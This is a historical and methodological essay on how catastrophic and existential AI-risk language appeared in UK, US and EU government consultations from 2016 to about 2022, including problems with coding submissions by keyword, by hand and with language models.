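# How frontier-risk language entered government AI consultations, 2017 to 2026

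## How government consultations work and how their submissions are analysed

In a public consultation, a government or parliament formally invites views before it settles a policy. Since 2017 the United States, Britain, the European Union, Australia and others have held many on artificial intelligence. Companies, universities, campaign groups and private citizens answer in writing, and officials usually publish the answers. These answers are generally called submissions, though the US government calls them comments and the UK Parliament calls them written evidence.

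Most submissions on AI deal with matters such as bias, privacy, copyright, jobs and compliance costs. A smaller group claims that the most capable AI systems could cause mass harm or escape human control. Frontier-risk language covers the many terms used for this claim between 2017 and 2026, including catastrophic risk (harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties), existential risk (human extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects) and loss of control (AI systems acting outside human direction when people cannot readily stop or correct them).

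It is hard to establish whether frontier-risk language grew or faded over the decade. Officials choose the questions, and people mostly write about what they are asked. Researchers choose how to count the language, and a poor method can produce a false trend.

### The main kinds of consultation

US federal agencies mostly consult through requests for information, or RFIs. An agency publishes a list of questions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone may reply. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, a comparison of AI consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia, trace American practice to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which required agencies to publish proposed rules and take comments before the rules took effect. An RFI usually comes before any rule is proposed, and the agency has no duty to respond to the comments.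 The White House's RFI for its AI Action Plan ran from 6 February to 15 March 2025, and Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, count 10,068 published comments.

In the British Parliament, select committees invite evidence from the public. A select committee is a cross-party group of members that investigates a subject and publishes a "call for evidence". Under the House of Commons (2022) guidance for witnesses, anyone may write and nobody has to answer every question, but submissions should keep to the inquiry's terms of reference. The committee then questions some people in person and usually publishes a report with recommendations. The government should reply within two months, but the committee cannot make ministers act. A claim about AI risk therefore has to persuade both the committee and the government, and it may persuade only the committee.

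The European Commission, which drafts EU law, added a questionnaire when it consulted on its 2020 white paper on AI (a statement of policy options). Respondents could rate their concerns on a fixed scale and also send free text. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) gathered 857 submissions from three rounds between February 2020 and April 2021, while the Commission was preparing the EU's AI Act. Of these, 348 contain both ratings and text, so each respondent's ratings can be compared with what they wrote, which few consultations allow.

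Australia's government often starts a consultation with a discussion paper, which sets out a problem and possible responses and asks for replies. Its industry department issued one on responsible AI on 1 June 2023 and took submissions until 4 August. It received 510 submissions and also held a virtual town hall and eleven roundtables. The interim response of January 2024 took up suggestions from particular submitters, including the software company Salesforce.

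### Who answers, and what they answer

The mix of respondents varies widely between consultations. Individuals wrote 74% of the 326 comments that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received in 2024 on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. In Australia, individuals wrote 36% of the published submissions and firms 24%. In Colombia, where the consultation was open for little more than a week, academics wrote 57.5% of the 73 replies. The mix also depends on timing. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina cite research on EU agencies in which early consultations drew more experts and non-business groups, while regulated industries dominated the late ones.

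Consultation submissions are not a representative sample of public opinion. In all three countries that Aaronson and Moreno studied, far less than one per cent of the population took part, and they argue that respondents tend to be insiders who already follow policy closely. Carvão and colleagues go too far in calling the Action Plan comments "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI", because the people who commented chose to do so. *Ready for What?* (2026), a study of how prepared people are for AI and robots, handles a similar problem better. It collected optional comments alongside its main survey and uses them as supporting context, without claiming that they show what stakeholders in general think.

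The questions shape the record as much as the respondents do. NTIA's notice had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Respondents who want to raise a subject that the questions leave out have to put it under another heading. In 2017 a House of Lords committee on AI asked, among other things, who gains from the technology, what its ethical implications are and what government should do. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre, wanted to warn about disasters. Beard (2017), in *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, put the warning under ethical implications, after a section on the distribution of benefits.

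The opening question of a different parliamentary inquiry was "What do you understand the term 'extreme risk' to mean?" *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues writing for the same centre, could therefore begin with definitions of extreme, global catastrophic and existential risk. The change in the question is enough to explain why the later document contains far more frontier-risk language, though a researcher who only counted words might conclude that CSER had grown more alarmed.

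### Framings and the words that carry them

A framing is a choice about what kind of problem AI mainly is. Three recur in submissions. The fairness framing focuses on discrimination, rights, transparency and accountability. The innovation framing focuses on growth, competitiveness and avoiding burdensome rules. The security framing focuses on national security, misuse by adversaries and competition with China.

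*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) offers a check on these definitions because it analyses manifestos, where people state their views plainly. One is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity. Another is from the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to develop without restraint, and a third is from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which puts marginalised communities first. Andreessen's text is a pure example of the innovation framing, and the Distributed AI Research Institute's is close to the fairness framing. No manifesto in the set centres on security.

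Submissions rarely use only one framing. In its response to the Action Plan request, the AI company Anthropic (2025) opens with support for America's "dominance and leadership" in AI, then warns about biological weapons, and later asks for faster permits for power lines. Frontier-risk language is therefore best treated as a claim that can appear within any framing. If coders give each document only one label, they miss the claim whenever the document is mainly about something else. Carvão and colleagues reduced this problem by giving each comment two of six possible labels.

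The vocabulary is awkward too. Every word that has carried the claim also has an everyday use.

| Word | Meaning as frontier-risk language | Other uses that a word search picks up |
|---|---|---|
| superintelligence | AI far more capable than people at nearly everything | product names and marketing |
| existential | threatening human extinction or a permanent loss of prospects | threats to democracy or to an occupation |
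| catastrophic | causing harm on the scale of mass casualties | any severe loss, such as "catastrophic" job cuts |
| alignment | making AI systems pursue the goals people intend | matching one country's rules to another's |
| loss of control | AI systems acting outside human direction | people losing control of their personal data |
| frontier | the most capable general-purpose models of the day | any leading-edge research or product |
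| systemic risk | the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models | failures that spread through banking |

Oldenburg and Papyshev trace the idea behind superintelligence to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1966 of an "intelligence explosion" in which machines improve themselves. In a January 2026 House of Lords debate, which Westminster Brief reproduces, a peer spoke of the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction". The House of Lords Library uses "loss of control" for the argument that future autonomous systems could evade human oversight, and adds that how likely this is remains uncertain. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote of "national security and public safety risks" and the need to test frontier models for them.

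### Three ways of coding submissions

Content analysis means sorting texts into defined categories by stated rules and counting the results. Researchers call the sorting "coding" and do it in three main ways.

The method that takes the least work is a keyword count. The researcher writes a list of words for each theme, and a program tags every text that contains one. *Ready for What?* uses this method and reports each theme's share of all theme tags. Because one comment can produce several tags, these shares cannot be read as percentages of comments. Keyword counts are transparent and anyone can repeat them, but they don't capture what a sentence asserts. For example, Wallace (2017), in *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords*, wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that there was little or no evidence for "hyperbolic fears" about AI, and listed human extinction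 among those fears. A search for "extinction" would wrongly count this submission as expressing concern about it.

Two measures describe how well a search works. Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong in the category, and Wallace's submission lowers it. Recall is the share of texts in the category that the search flags. A researcher can estimate precision by reading the flagged texts, but recall is harder to estimate because it requires reading the texts the search did not flag.

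In hand coding, people read the texts and apply a written codebook. They can tell a warning from a dismissal. They are slow, though, and they disagree, so the usual practice is for two coders to read the same sample separately and compare. Raw agreement can flatter them badly when a category is rare. Suppose 4% of comments raise frontier risk, and two coders each tag 4% of comments at random without reading a word. They will still agree about 92% of the time (0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.04), nearly always on comments that neither tagged. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

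κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the agreement the coders reached and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict.

The newest method is to have a large language model apply the codebook. Carvão and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on comments about the 2025 Action Plan, then ran the whole set through Gemini because it was cheaper. The two models agreed on about 99% of labels for type of institution and about 85% for "worldview". The 99% also needs correcting for chance, because 9,318 of the 9,583 comments in the final data fell under "civil society", a group that included private individuals. If the test comments had a similar mix, chance alone would give about 95% agreement, and kappa would be roughly 0.8, which is good but not near-perfect. The worldview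 labels, which matter more here, are less reliable still. The prompt included lists of key phrases, along with an instruction not to rely on them alone, and "containment" appears under both "Safety Advocate" and "National Security Hawk".

Agreement between coders does not show that they are measuring the right thing. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina tested this on the 348 EU submissions with both text and ratings. They had a language model, Qwen3.5, score each text five times, from 0 to 5, for concern about safety, rights and explainability (whether people can get an intelligible account of a system's decision). The five runs agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations above 0.99, but the scores barely correlated with the ratings that the same respondents had given. The correlation was 0.18 for rights, 0.10 for explainability and 0.03 for safety.

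The model judged whether a text talked about safety risks, while the questionnaire asked how concerned the respondent was. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina point out this difference, and they do not treat the questionnaire as ground truth either. Their result is strong evidence against reading a text score as a measure of private worry, but weaker evidence against using a model to find which documents make a particular claim. The right way to test that second use is to compare the model's output with a sample that careful human readers have already coded.

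Nobody seems to have applied any of these methods to AI submissions over several years under one scheme. A search of the literature found only studies of single consultations or single laws, such as Bakiner's 2023 analysis of 302 responses to the draft AI Act, which Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise, and a three-country comparison by Aaronson and Moreno. The three rounds in Batzdorfer and Santagiustina's data span 14 months. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) covers a longer period, but for newspapers, applying one set of indicators to *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to June 2016. A history of frontier-risk language in consultations from 2017 to 2026 therefore has to draw on the separate studies, the submissions and official reports, and its claims about rises and falls in that language are less certain than they would be with one coded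 dataset.

### Three passages and one search

A search of submissions for "catastrophic" and "existential" would match the first two of the following quotations but not the third. Beard (2017) discussed "the potential for future advances in AI to pose catastrophic risk". The GETTING-Plurality Research Network (2025), a group of scholars based at Harvard, warned that AI's power to manipulate voters "will pose an existential challenge to free societies and national security". In the same 2025 consultation, Anthropic argued that if there is evidence that "AI systems pose critical national security risks", developers should have to test for them. Anthropic's preceding sentence gives biological weapons and cybersecurity as the relevant domains.

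| Passage | Does the search flag it? | Is it frontier-risk language? |
|---|---|---|
| Beard, 2017 | yes | yes |
| GETTING-Plurality Research Network, 2025 | yes | no, it concerns elections |
| Anthropic, 2025 | no | yes |

The search gets one of the three right, and even the "no" in the middle row depends on the unit of analysis. A few lines earlier, the GETTING-Plurality scholars write that AI lowers the barriers to developing nuclear and biological weapons. Someone coding sentence by sentence would reject the election passage and accept the weapons passage, while someone coding whole documents would have to decide whether one clause in six pages is enough to count the document. Both rules are defensible, but using one for 2017 and the other for 2025 would create a false trend.

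Adding words to the list is of limited help. "Frontier" would flag Anthropic's submission, but also the company's forecast of how much electricity it will take to train a frontier model. "National security" would flag the testing passage, but also the election passage and many submissions about defence contracts and chip exports. Anthropic also asked for a study of how to ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models". A search for "loss of control" would miss that phrase, and a human reader may be unsure how to classify it, since "control" could mean protection from thieves, from the model's own behaviour, or both.

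In the same month, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, used wording similar to Anthropic's when it urged the White House to adopt third-party audits under a national security heading (*CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits*, 2025).

### How a search can report a fall that did not happen

Suppose, with invented figures, that a consultation draws 1,000 comments, 40 of which raise frontier risk. A keyword search finds 30 of the 40, with no false hits. Two years later, a second consultation draws another 1,000 comments and again 40 raise frontier risk, but 20 of them now refer to national security testing and use none of the keywords. The search finds 15 of the other 20, the same three-quarters share as before. Then suppose that the second consultation also drew 9,000 comments from individuals, none of whom mention frontier risk.

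| Invented figures | First consultation | Second consultation | Second, with 9,000 more comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Comments raising frontier risk | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Comments the search finds | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| True share | 4% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Share according to the search | 3% | 1.5% | 0.15% |

Between the first two columns, the number of people making the claim stays the same, but the search's recall drops from 75% to 37.5%, so a researcher who trusts the search would report that the share had halved. In the last column, the reported share is a twentieth of what it was in the first, because the change in vocabulary halves it and the larger number of submissions cuts it by a further factor of ten.

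The crowd can also mislead in the other direction. If 1% of the 9,000 individuals raised frontier risk, they would add 90 comments, for a total of 130. The number of people making the claim would more than triple, while its share of all comments would fall from 4% to 1.3%. A reader needs both the count and the share, preferably broken down by type of respondent. A jump of this size is realistic, since NTIA received 326 comments in 2024 and the Action Plan request drew more than 10,000 a year later.

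The obvious remedy is to check the search's recall, but this is laborious. In the first consultation, the search leaves 970 comments unflagged, of which 10 are relevant. In the second, it leaves 985, of which 25 are relevant. A researcher who reads a random 200 of the unflagged comments from each consultation should expect to find about two relevant ones in the first and five in the second. Numbers that small could easily differ by chance. To be confident that the search had deteriorated, the researcher would have to read most of the unflagged comments, which would leave little reason to use a search.

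Pooling consultations of different sizes causes a related error. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on US rulemaking, measures which groups' arguments language models tend to reproduce. Models write about the same number of claims whether a consultation is large or small, so a group's claim in a small consultation is three to four times as likely to be matched. Labour groups' claims sit mostly in small consultations, so pooling made labour look over-represented by a factor of two to four, even if the matching within each consultation was random. The researchers corrected the error by comparing each group's share with the share expected by chance within each consultation. Comparisons across years need the same kind of correction.

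### What the published record leaves out

Some submissions are never published. Australia's department published 447 of the 510 it received, because some writers asked for confidentiality. A Commons committee can accept evidence in confidence, withhold a writer's name or decline to publish a submission. Aaronson and Moreno left Canada out of their comparison partly because, for privacy reasons, it does not publish comments. They also could not check who attended Australia's roundtables and town hall, because the department released no details about participants.

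Much persuasion happens outside consultations. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina cite research on platform companies in Brussels showing that large firms get repeated high-level meetings with European Commissioners, while smaller associations meet junior officials or no one. A company with that kind of access can save its real requests for the meetings. If its submission omits an issue, that is therefore weak evidence that the company doesn't care about it, and an official who adopts the company's wording may have heard it in a meeting with no transcript.

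Even when submissions are public, tracing how their wording enters policy can be hard. The GETTING-Plurality submission, for example, allows the government to reuse its contents without attribution, so an official plan could include a phrase from it without naming the source.

Motives are even harder to infer from submissions. In the EU data, business associations scored one standard deviation higher on concern in their texts than in their questionnaire answers, relative to other respondents. Public authorities scored 0.7 standard deviations lower in their texts. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina discuss why the associations might have been performing for regulators, including reputation and the wish to look like responsible managers of a risk, but they do not conclude that this happened. The conventions of position papers, differences in expertise or a different reading of the two tasks could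 produce the same gap.

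## 2016 to 2018: research institutes raise catastrophic risk and committees set it aside

Frontier-risk language reached the British Parliament before 2017. In March 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which scrutinises the government's science policy, opened an inquiry into robotics and AI. It invited views on jobs and skills, how well Britain was using the technology, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues. The committee received 67 submissions and heard 12 witnesses, according to its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016).

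### Five submissions from one circle

At least five of the 67 submissions came from a small circle of people and institutes with an interest in extreme risks. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, CSER in Cambridge, the Global Priorities Project (a joint venture between the Oxford institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism) and the Future of Life Institute (an American non-profit) sent one together. The Global Priorities Project also sent its own. Simon Beard of CSER and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Oxford institute wrote separately, as did Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who had founded CSER with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn of Skype. Price coordinated his submission, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, with Beard's. Because of these ties, the five submissions represented fewer than five independent opinions.

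Price based the argument on the work of I. J. Good, the mathematician behind the idea of an "intelligence explosion". In the 1960s Good tried to estimate the economic value of an ultra-intelligent machine. He started from an estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth a hundred thousand million pounds to the economy, and supposed that the machine might be worth a million times as much. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the effect could be enormously good or enormously bad. Price thought that we had learned little more about the sign in fifty years of research, but that the incentive had changed. Every step towards artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, would now have great commercial value, and Price thought this would push the world in that direction by default.

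Price cited a survey in which most AI researchers thought such a machine would more likely than not be built well within the century. He concluded that a single intervention would not be enough, because the problem would keep changing as the field advanced. He argued that government should instead set up a standing body under its Chief Scientific Adviser to monitor the long-term future of AI. He wanted the long-term remit written in from the start because short-term concerns would otherwise always push long-term ones aside.

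Price's vocabulary shows the difficulty with word searches. He wrote about superintelligence and "long-term issues", and quoted Alan Turing's expectation that machines would at some stage "take control". The submission does not contain the words "catastrophic" or "extinction", and "existential" appears only in CSER's name.

### The "Terminator" question

At a House of Commons Science and Technology Committee session on 24 May 2016, the Labour MP Graham Stringer half apologised before asking whether AI might ever get out of control like the weapons system in the "Terminator" films (*Oral evidence*, 2016). Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, replied that the "sci-fi route" would distract everyone from jobs, growth and investment. Nick Jennings, speaking for a Royal Society working group on machine learning, said that this would not trouble anyone in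 the room during their lifetime. When Stringer asked about the more distant future, Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, answered that good regulation would prevent those scenarios. At the end of the session the committee's chair, Nicola Blackwood, thanked the witnesses and drew the discussion back "from the apocalyptic abyss".

Buckingham and Jennings agreed, but for different reasons. Jennings made a forecast. Buckingham's argument was about attention, and it would still have some force if the forecast were wrong, because MPs have limited time and the jobs question was already pressing.

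Cotton-Barratt, who gave evidence next, told the committee that across several surveys the average expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. These estimates are in tension with Jennings's assurance, although Jennings was talking about a runaway weapons system and Cotton-Barratt about general ability, and the two need not arrive together. Cotton-Barratt also acknowledged that the experts surveyed might be optimists, since they had chosen to work in the field.

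Blackwood then asked what legislators should do. Cotton-Barratt said it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term questions and that Parliament should not try to write them, but should make sure that rules for present systems would still work if capabilities improved radically. The advice was sensible but gave the committee very little to put in a recommendation.

### What the Commons committee kept

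The committee's report of October 2016 cited the institutes fairly often, but mostly on subjects other than catastrophic risk. The MPs quoted the Global Priorities Project on whether new jobs would replace lost ones. They cited it again on a move by DeepMind's AlphaGo program, in its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, that commentators at first took for a malfunction. They quoted Cotton-Barratt on transparency and medical privacy.

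The committee put even research on loss of control in a passage on verification, which means checking that a system works as intended. It mentioned work by DeepMind and Oxford academics on a "kill switch" that would let people interrupt an AI system without the system learning to avoid interruption, and a June 2016 paper on AI safety by researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The committee thus presented the technical side of the institutes' concern as a problem of software testing.

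Early in the report the committee quoted Stephen Hawking and three co-authors, who warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". The conclusions did not take up this warning. The MPs listed the ethical issues that needed serious attention as verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety, and judged it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations". They did recommend a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, to study the implications of "recent and potential developments" and advise on any regulation needed to limit the technology's progress.

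The proposal resembles Price's standing body but lacks the long-term remit he thought essential. It is impossible to tell whether he influenced it, because Jennings had separately told the MPs that the Warnock Commission, which considered embryo research, was a good model. Tania Mathias, by then the committee's interim chair, told the press that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled Star Wars, according to wired-gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016).

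### The White House answers the same question

In the same months, the White House's science office held several workshops about AI and issued a request for information, which drew 161 responses. Respondents including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote about smarter-than-human systems. The resulting report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 12 October 2016, the same day the Commons committee published its own.

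The American officials dealt with superintelligence more directly than the MPs had. They agreed with the experts who expected general AI to be at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about it should have little effect on current policy. They argued that government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It should tackle existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research into the longer-term ones. They also wanted officials to watch for technical milestones.

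This is a better argument than calling the subject science fiction because it does not depend on the forecast being right, though it does assume that near-term work is good preparation for the long-term problem. Price had doubted a similar assumption when he predicted that short-term concerns would always get more attention. The officials' proposal to track milestones partly addressed his worry, since it made someone responsible for noticing if the forecast proved wrong.

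### The Lords ask for "pragmatic solutions"

The House of Lords appointed its own Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June 2017, with Lord Clement-Jones as chairman, to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. The committee's *Call for evidence* (2017), published on 19 July, contained 11 questions and set a deadline of 6 September. The committee limited each submission to six sides of A4 and said it was looking for "pragmatic solutions", with practical examples where possible.

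None of the 11 questions mentioned extreme risk. The first asked how AI was likely to develop over the next 5, 10 and 20 years. The 20-year horizon ended in 2037, a few years before the middle dates that Cotton-Barratt had given the Commons. A note on the ethics question suggested privacy, consent, safety, diversity and the impact on democracy as possible topics. Of these, only safety had an obvious connection to catastrophic risk.

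Some of the main disputants met in Westminster that same evening. Two all-party parliamentary groups, informal associations of MPs and peers, held a joint meeting on the question "How do we make AI safe for humans?" The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* lists four speakers: Shahar Avin of CSER; Nick Bostrom, director of the Future of Humanity Institute; Edward Felten, former deputy chief technology officer at the White House; and Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath. Lord Rees chaired the meeting.

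Bryson told the meeting that good outcomes depended on attending to people as well as technology. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's account of the evening, Bostrom, who spoke next, disagreed with the earlier speakers and called the chance of a superior general AI "very real". Bryson (2018) later wrote in a blog post that she would have corrected two things in Bostrom's talk if she had spoken after him. She also argued in the post that AI is best thought of as a gradient. A single step change looks like a singularity, after which prediction fails, but many step changes can add up to something smooth. If progress is gradual, governments can adjust their rules as they go and have less reason to prepare for a sudden loss of control.

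### What people sent to the Lords

The Lords committee received 207 pieces of written evidence, according to the UK Parliament's *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence*. The contributors included Microsoft, IBM and Fujitsu, the trade body techUK, the Royal Society, the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator), and the governments of Canada and Japan. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Cambridge institute that Price directed, also contributed.

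CSER's submission put its warning about catastrophic risk under the ethics question, between a section on who benefits from AI and one on governance. In the governance section, Beard considered how government intervention might make the problem worse as well as better. This order suited a committee that had asked about winners and losers. It also meant that peers read the warning from people who were not obviously hostile to AI and did not assume that regulation would solve the problem.

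At least two of the 207 submissions, just under 1%, raised the claim as a serious concern. If ten more had done so, the share would still be below 6%. The two are Beard's and that of the Future of Humanity Institute, which the Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) describes as explicit about long-term safety. Both come from university institutes that exist to study such risks. The Leverhulme Centre's submission, which Stephen Cave wrote with help from CSER staff, is a possible third. A researcher could make a full count from the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Written evidence volume* (2018), which collects the evidence in one document.

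Ansgar Koene, a researcher at the University of Nottingham, answered the ethics question almost entirely in terms of bias in *Written evidence (AIC0208)* (Koene, 2017). He distinguished bias that a task requires, such as putting frail patients first, from bias that it does not require and that often goes unnoticed unless somebody looks for it. He wanted a neutral auditor to certify AI systems under confidentiality agreements, so that firms would not have to publish their code. One of his examples was Joy Buolamwini, an African-American researcher at MIT who had to put on a white mask before generic face-detection software would detect her face.

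Koene also expected growth to continue for about five years while companies worked through the straightforward uses of pattern-matching. After that, he thought, progress would depend on scientific breakthroughs that more data and processing power might not supply. This forecast left little room for superintelligence. The submission does not argue against the institutes' claim. It treats AI as a fairness problem throughout, so the claim hardly comes up.

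Bryson, by contrast, addressed the alarm and rejected it. *Tomorrow comes today*, the University of Bath's introduction to Bryson's answers to the committee, describes the field as "beset by alarmist sentiments" with little bearing on the actual risks. Bryson thought that AI was already affecting democracy, security and the global economy in ways the public did not yet know well, and that policymakers were doing too little about it. Wallace, a supporter of the industry, also dismissed fears of extinction on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, but agreed with Bryson about very little else.

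Professional computer scientists replied through the UK Computing Research Committee, an expert panel shared by the British Computer Society, the Institution of Engineering and Technology and the Council of Professors and Heads of Computing. Chris Johnson, head of computing science at Glasgow, coordinated its response. DeepMind, the Google-owned AI company in London, had more direct contact with the peers, who visited it on 13 September 2017, a week after their deadline. It had written to the Commons committee in 2016, and the passages the MPs used from that submission covered jobs, digital skills and the possible role of AI in autonomous weapons. Companies were not yet an important source of frontier-risk language in consultations.

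### "Far more mundane, yet still pressing"

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* in April 2018. In the summary, the peers wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". They said they had discussed superintelligent machines but believed that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Another Lords committee returned to the question in 2024, in a report on large language models.

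The chapter on mitigating risks has three parts: legal liability, criminal misuse of AI and data, and autonomous weapons. Elsewhere the committee dealt with prejudice in automated systems, data monopolies, jobs and inequality. It thought AI-specific regulation "not appropriate at this stage" and left oversight to existing regulators. It also proposed five ethical principles, a global summit on norms for AI, and a voluntary scheme for telling consumers when AI makes significant decisions about them.

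The committee was more receptive to the institutes' work on criminal misuse than to their concerns about superintelligence. In February 2018 researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute, CSER, OpenAI and other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on crimes and attacks that AI would make easier. The peers cited it on automated phishing in their opening pages and gave criminal misuse its own section. They also urged research funders to make applicants show that they had considered how others might misuse their work.

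One of the five principles, that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings, does sound like frontier-risk language. *Can we build AI that doesn’t turn on us?* (2018), on the UK Human Rights Blog, treated it as the main recommendation and described the proposed AI code as a way to reduce the risks of AI "outstripping human intelligence". That reading is hard to reconcile with the committee's summary, which called such fears unrealistic. But a coder who saw only the principle could easily classify it as loss of control because it mentions autonomous power and destruction, although it applies equally to a drone or a chatbot that lies to customers.

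### Why the committee took this view

In the summary, the peers stated their judgement on superintelligence as a belief, without arguing for it. The inquiry suggests several reasons. The peers had asked for practical solutions, and for each risk they took up, an existing body could act. The Law Commission could clarify liability, research funders could question applicants, and the Cabinet Office could add AI to its cyber-security strategy. The catastrophic claim came with no comparable task for an existing body, and the standing body that Price had recommended to the Commons committee in 2016 would have been a new institution.

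Bostrom appeared with the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge at the first evidence session of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, according to the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. The Entrepreneurs Network observes that he did not go into the risks there, although his institute had done so in writing. Since Bryson and Wallace were calling the fears exaggerated, a committee of non-specialists could reasonably have concluded that the field did not take the risks very seriously.

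In the same paragraph of the summary, straight after dismissing superintelligence, the peers wrote that the public and policymakers had a responsibility to understand what AI could and could not do. A further reason for the dismissal seems to be that they regarded exaggeration as harmful in itself, because it leaves people worrying about the wrong kinds of AI.

These are good reasons to spend most of a report on other things, but they do not support the stronger claim that the fears were out of kilter with reality. In the surveys Cotton-Barratt had described to the Commons, the average expert expected human-level AI within a few decades. The peers could have doubted those surveys, as Cotton-Barratt himself partly did, but they would have needed to explain why. They could instead have taken the White House's position that the long-term concern was legitimate but did not change what to do now.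 That would have led to much the same recommendations without their having to judge the future of the technology.

### Objections, loud and quiet

The clearest protest came within days from The Entrepreneurs Network, a think tank that speaks for entrepreneurs, which said the peers may have missed "the existential risk in the room". Its best evidence was a 2017 survey of AI researchers, who on average gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years. They expected AI to translate languages better than people by 2024, write high-school essays by 2026 and do a surgeon's work by 2053. The survey has held up better than the committee's judgement. Language models were writing passable school essays by 2023, about three years ahead of the forecast.

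The network's other arguments are weaker. It recalled that Lord Kelvin had thought heavier-than-air flight impossible and that Lord Rutherford had called atomic power "moonshine". Eminent people misjudge technology in both directions, so these anecdotes are not evidence of who was wrong in 2018. The network also said that 14% of experts believe AI might be "soon, superintelligent, and hostile". That figure combines three separate judgements, and the network did not explain how it was calculated. It was more careful in pointing out that most experts expected the arrival of such machines to be positive overall.

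The network suggested that the committee talk to Lord Rees, a fellow member of the Lords and co-founder of CSER. The Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018. According to the transcript, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, Rees welcomed the report as "timely and balanced". He talked about algorithms that cannot explain a prison sentence or a credit rating, facial recognition in restaurants, the redistribution of wealth from technology firms, and better pay and status for carers. He also summarised *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and noted that it focused on the near term.

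Rees raised the long-term question only at the end, and did not criticise the committee for its answer. He said machines would struggle to learn about human behaviour because real life is much slower than a computer game. If they ever overcame that, their faster thoughts and reactions "could then give them advantages over us". DeepMind's staff had grown more confident after its AlphaGo Zero program reached a goal years earlier than they expected, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought such projections would remain science fiction for a long time. Rees did not choose between them, and told the House it was crucial to be aware of AI's potential.

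## 2018 to 2022: consultations about ethics principles and risk-based rules

A month after Lord Rees and his colleagues debated *AI in the UK*, the European Commission published draft ethics guidelines for AI and asked the public to comment. For the next four years, most official consultations on AI were about turning principles such as fairness, transparency and human oversight into checklists, standards and laws. Frontier-risk language still appeared, but only marginally, in a disputed passage of the EU guidelines, in technical arguments about which systems a law should cover, and in a parliamentary inquiry into disasters of all kinds.

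### Where the common vocabulary came from

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people from companies, universities, consumer organisations and trade unions to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. Their first job was to write voluntary guidance for developers. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) set out ten requirements: accountability, data governance, design for all users, human oversight, non-discrimination, respect for human autonomy, privacy, robustness, safety and transparency.

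The experts drew much of this from earlier work, including an academic comparison of six sets of principles. The six included the Future of Life Institute's 2017 Asilomar AI Principles and the five principles of the Lords AI committee. The experts adopted four headings from medical ethics (do good, do no harm, respect autonomy, be fair) and added "explicability", meaning that people should be able to understand a system and find out who is responsible for it.

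These headings left little room for catastrophic risk. The Asilomar list has separate principles on catastrophic and existential risks and on AI systems that improve themselves, but medical ethics has no equivalent of either. The nearest heading is "do no harm", which the experts explained mainly in terms of dignity, privacy, discrimination, manipulation and the environment.

*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), written by the group's coordinator, described the decision to start from fundamental rights as an important step towards common ground. European law already protected those rights, so engineers, companies and unions could agree that software should not discriminate without first agreeing on a moral theory.

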